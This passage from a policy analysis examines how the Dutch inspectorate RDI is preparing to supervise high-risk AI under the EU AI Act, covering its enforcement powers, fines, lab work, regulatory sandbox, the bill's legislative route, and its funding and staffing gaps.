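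- **Undercover acquisition:** Inspectors may give a false identity to obtain an AI system or gain access to it. They must afterwards write a report on why this was necessary, which false details they gave and what they found.
- **Entry into homes:** Inspectors may enter a home without the resident's consent, for instance if someone runs a business there, but only with prior permission from an examining magistrate.
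- **Orders against online sellers and platforms:** If nothing else can remove a serious risk, the authority may order whoever is able to do so to take down online content, restrict access to it or display a warning. If they do not comply, it may order an internet service provider to restrict access to the site or app. The examining magistrate must approve each order, and no order may lead to the blocking or filtering of internet traffic.

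For radio equipment, a new Article 15.7d would extend Articles 15.7a to 15.7c of the Telecommunicatiewet to high-risk AI, rather than restate these powers. The EU's market surveillance regulation requires member states to let their authorities acquire products undercover, enter business premises and act against online sellers, for both radio equipment and AI. The two statutes should therefore differ more in their conditions and procedures than in what inspectors can do.

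The RDI could punish different offences for radio equipment and critical infrastructure. For radio equipment, the bill's list of offences includes breaches by notified bodies. The list for infrastructure includes failure to register a system or to correct one that the provider wrongly classed as not high-risk. However, the article on registering high-risk AI in critical infrastructure still contains only the placeholder "PM".

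### Fines

The maximum fines are the same under both statutes, because the bill takes them from Article 99 of the AI Act. Under Article 99(4), a company that breaks its main obligations for high-risk AI can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 99(5), a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority or notified body can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of that turnover, whichever is higher.

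For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A manufacturer with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million for breaching the high-risk requirements, and one with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. The authority must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and what the company did to limit the harm.

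In infrastructure cases, the RDI could also charge the company for the supervision. If a company ignored an order, the RDI could carry out the necessary measures itself and bill the company.

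## How is the RDI preparing, and what does it still lack?

The RDI cannot use any of these powers yet. It has spent several years preparing. It chairs two working groups of supervisors, runs an AI lab and has helped to lead a sandbox pilot. But when the cabinet published the bill in April 2026, it had not decided how to fund the supervision, and the bill still had to go through most of the legislative process. The RDI's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not describe any inspections of AI in radio equipment.

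Nearly all the evidence about the RDI's preparation comes from its own plans and reports. These are good evidence that a meeting took place or that a lab exists, but weaker evidence that inspectors could assess a high-risk AI system.

### Working groups, training and standards

AI was one of five themes in the RDI's annual plan of February 2024, *Netwerksamenwerking voor een betrouwbare digitale infrastructuur*. That year the RDI chaired the Dutch working group on AI, in which more than twenty supervisors share knowledge. According to its annual report for 2024, *Een veranderende digitale wereld vraagt om samenwerking*, the RDI also chaired a European group that works with the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

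The European group met six times in 2025 so that supervisors in different countries would judge similar AI systems the same way. The RDI writes in its 2025 annual report that supervisors from about 40 other member states took part, which cannot be right because the EU has only 27 members. The number may refer to authorities rather than countries.

In 2025, the RDI and the AP organised their cooperation under the name AI Coördinatie Centrum and agreed how to direct the work between supervisors. The coordinating roles therefore have an organisation but not yet a legal basis. The annual report does not give the centre's staff or budget.

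The RDI worked with the European Commission and UNESCO on a training project for supervisors. UNESCO trained about 700 supervisors from more than 15 EU countries, using case studies and interactive games, and the partners presented the results at a congress in December 2025. The courses teach supervisors to assess an AI system together with the setting where it is used and the other laws that apply there. This suits critical infrastructure, where whether a system counts as high-risk can depend on who uses it. The annual report does not mention how many of the 700 work for the RDI.

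The RDI also helps to write European standards for AI. Manufacturers of radio equipment with high-risk AI will need such standards if they want to assess their own products. But the RDI does not name the AI standards it worked on, so its influence on them is hard to judge. It is much more specific about the Cyber Resilience Act, for which it supplies the project leader of the most important standard.

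### What the labs and inspectors have examined

In February 2024 the RDI was still planning steps towards an AI lab. Later that year it told parliament, in its *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI*, that the lab was operational.

Much of the lab's early work was about generative AI. With the national cyber security centre, it wrote guidance on the safe use of systems built on general-purpose models. It also studied how chatbots can leak data, and found the standard version of ChatGPT vulnerable. These are security problems, whereas the RDI's work under the AI Act would mostly be about physical safety, such as whether a system releases extinguishing gas in time. Since 2025 the lab has also had a forensic branch, which is supposed to give inspectors legally sound evidence. The RDI would need such evidence when a company disputes its findings, but the annual report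 gives no example.

The RDI told parliament in 2024 that it already assessed the risks of AI systems in its regular supervision. Neither annual report describes such an assessment, not even of the telecom network algorithms that the cabinet gave as its example.

In 2024, the RDI's lab for connected devices examined products including smart door locks and charging points for electric cars. Many fell short of the cybersecurity requirements then in preparation, often because they accepted weak passwords or communicated insecurely. AI in a smart door lock could be a safety component, so the RDI has some experience with relevant products. But these cybersecurity tests do not show whether the AI in a lock works safely, for example by letting people out during a fire.

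For infrastructure, the nearest equivalent is an inspection of 21 providers of essential services in energy and digital infrastructure. The RDI checked how well they kept track of their equipment and found no violations. A few had incomplete records of their operational technology, the systems that control physical processes, partly because staff entered the data by hand. An operator with gaps in these records might also struggle to tell an inspector which of its controls use AI.

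The Irish and Swiss authorities assessed the RDI's supervision of radio equipment and, by the RDI's account, gave it good results. In 2025 two other European authorities reviewed its supervision of measuring and weighing instruments and were similarly positive. These reviews support the cabinet's view that the RDI knows how to supervise products, but neither covered AI.

### The sandbox

The ten supervisors plan to run one regulatory sandbox for all sectors. According to the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, they would give developers legal and technical advice on meeting the AI Act's requirements, but no computing infrastructure or data. They are supposed to be flexible and open to innovation, but they cannot suspend any rules.

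Such advice could be valuable in the RDI's areas because it is so unclear which systems are high-risk. The maker of a wireless smoke alarm, for example, could ask about its AI while it can still change the design cheaply. The cabinet's letter does not explain how an application would reach the right supervisor from the joint sandbox. An application about radio equipment would presumably go to the RDI, but if the device were also a toy, the NVWA would probably have to take part.

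The AP and the RDI started a sandbox pilot in 2024, evaluated it in 2025 and published a proposal for the permanent version. In April 2026 the RDI expected the sandbox to start properly that year. It is unclear whether it has opened since. When the cabinet wrote its letter, the AI Act's deadline was August 2026, and the VVD asked whether the Netherlands would meet it.

According to the Tweede Kamer's record, the VVD also asked where a physical sandbox would be and whether the whole country could become one. Under the cabinet's design there would be no test site and no exemption from the rules, so both questions are largely moot. This also partly answers JA21's call for safeguards against experiments that endanger safety or fundamental rights. D66 asked how start-ups and research institutes with little legal capacity would get into the sandbox. That is a more serious problem, because they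 probably need the advice most.

### The bill's route

The Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat set out these steps in April 2026:

1. The public can comment on the draft for six weeks, until about 1 June 2026.
2. Meanwhile, each intended supervisor tests whether it can carry out and enforce the bill. The justice ministry, the AP, the advisory board on regulatory burden and the council for the judiciary also review it.
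3. The cabinet revises the bill and sends it to the Council of State, which advises on legislation.
4. The cabinet deals with that advice and secures full funding for the bill, and then submits it to the Tweede Kamer.
5. Both chambers of parliament must approve the bill before it can take effect.

The fourth step makes the timetable depend on funding. If ministers cannot agree on the money, the bill does not reach parliament and the RDI does not get its powers.

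The AFM, the financial markets supervisor, had completed its test of the bill by mid-June. It found the bill workable in essence but wanted changes to the division of tasks and to conditions such as capacity and data sharing, according to Drimble's *Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening uitvoerbaar, maar aanpassingen nodig voor effectief toezicht* (2026). The RDI had to do the same test, but there appears to be no published result, which would be the best single document on whether the RDI thinks it can do the job. The RDI would probably share some of the AFM's concerns, since its 2024 position paper had already asked for enough money and staff and for a firm legal basis for exchanging information between supervisors.

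It is also unclear whether the bill had reached the Council of State by December 2026.

### Duties without a supervisor

The AI Act binds companies even if the Dutch bill is late. In April, the cabinet expected the bill to be late and accepted the delay to design the supervision carefully.

The delay already matters for the AI Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025 and would be enforced by the AP. It has had little effect so far in the RDI's areas, because the first high-risk rules there apply only from 2 December 2027. If the implementation act is not in force by then, a data centre could install a fire-suppression system that breaks the AI Act, and the RDI could not use the Act to have it corrected or withdrawn. The ministerial regulation that divides infrastructure between the RDI and the ILT must also be ready by then.

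JA21 asked which powers supervisors can use in the meantime. The RDI still has its powers under older laws. For example, it can act against a router whose AI disturbs other radio traffic, but not against the developer's use of poor training data.

The CDA wanted to know how the cabinet would give companies and citizens legal certainty during this period. The VVD asked whether the European Commission might start infringement proceedings, and the PRO group complained that the Netherlands regularly implements digital laws too late.

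### Money and staff

In October 2025, *Verantwoord verweven*, the RDI's plan for 2026 to 2030, put a strong focus on AI supervision in 2026. But the RDI added that it could take on the task only with enough structural funding, and it set the same condition for the Cyber Resilience Act. The RDI is part of a ministry, so it could hardly refuse a task that the law gives to its minister. The condition is better read as a warning that it could not supervise responsibly without the money.

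In April, the cabinet wrote that the new tasks might require extra money, or that supervisors might have to move money from existing work. It did not promise extra funding and said that supervisors were still calculating the costs. The PRO group thought costs would rise, perhaps considerably.

| Year | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Turnover or budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 482.4 | €90.5 million |
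| 2025 | 497.4 | €101.5 million |
| 2026 (planned) | 530 | €111.8 million |
| 2030 (planned) | 509 | – |

The RDI's staff grew by a third between 2021 and 2025, but neither its reports nor its plan gives a separate figure for AI staff, so the growth does not show how many people would supervise AI. The RDI also plans to have 21 fewer full-time jobs in 2030 than in 2026, which is odd because the high-risk rules and the Cyber Resilience Act will both apply by then. Perhaps it counted only work it was sure would be funded.

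Each ministry normally pays for its own supervisors, which is part of the problem. The RDI's 2026 budget includes €26.9 million from seven ministries other than its own. Coordinating AI supervision would help inspectorates under several ministries, so each ministry has a reason to let another pay. In 2024 the RDI suggested central funding from the whole government instead, and pointed out to members of parliament that they have the final say over the budget.

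### Expertise and existing work

D66 asked whether the supervisors have enough technical expertise in AI, and whether the cabinet agrees that new tasks must not put existing ones under pressure. The CDA feared that the law would assign tasks that supervisors lacked the money or specialists to carry out. The April letter does not settle either point.

The RDI's existing work is under pressure. In late 2024, it joined the other product inspectorates in warning the minister about online imports, which are too numerous for supervisors to check. An outside evaluation for the ministry concluded that the RDI's supervision of digging work was not visible enough, and the RDI wants more inspection capacity for it in some regions. It also has to get to know the organisations that the Cyberbeveiligingswet brings under its supervision, including public bodies it has never supervised. If the cabinet chose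 to fund AI supervision from existing budgets, the money would have to come from work like this.

Recruiting would not be easy either, since AI specialists are scarce, as JA21 pointed out. The RDI can train its own staff, but it spent a smaller share of its staff costs on training in 2025 (1.48%) than in 2024 (2.07%). Based on its staff numbers and average staff costs, spending fell from roughly €1.2 million to €0.9 million. These figures may not include courses that others paid for, such as UNESCO's.
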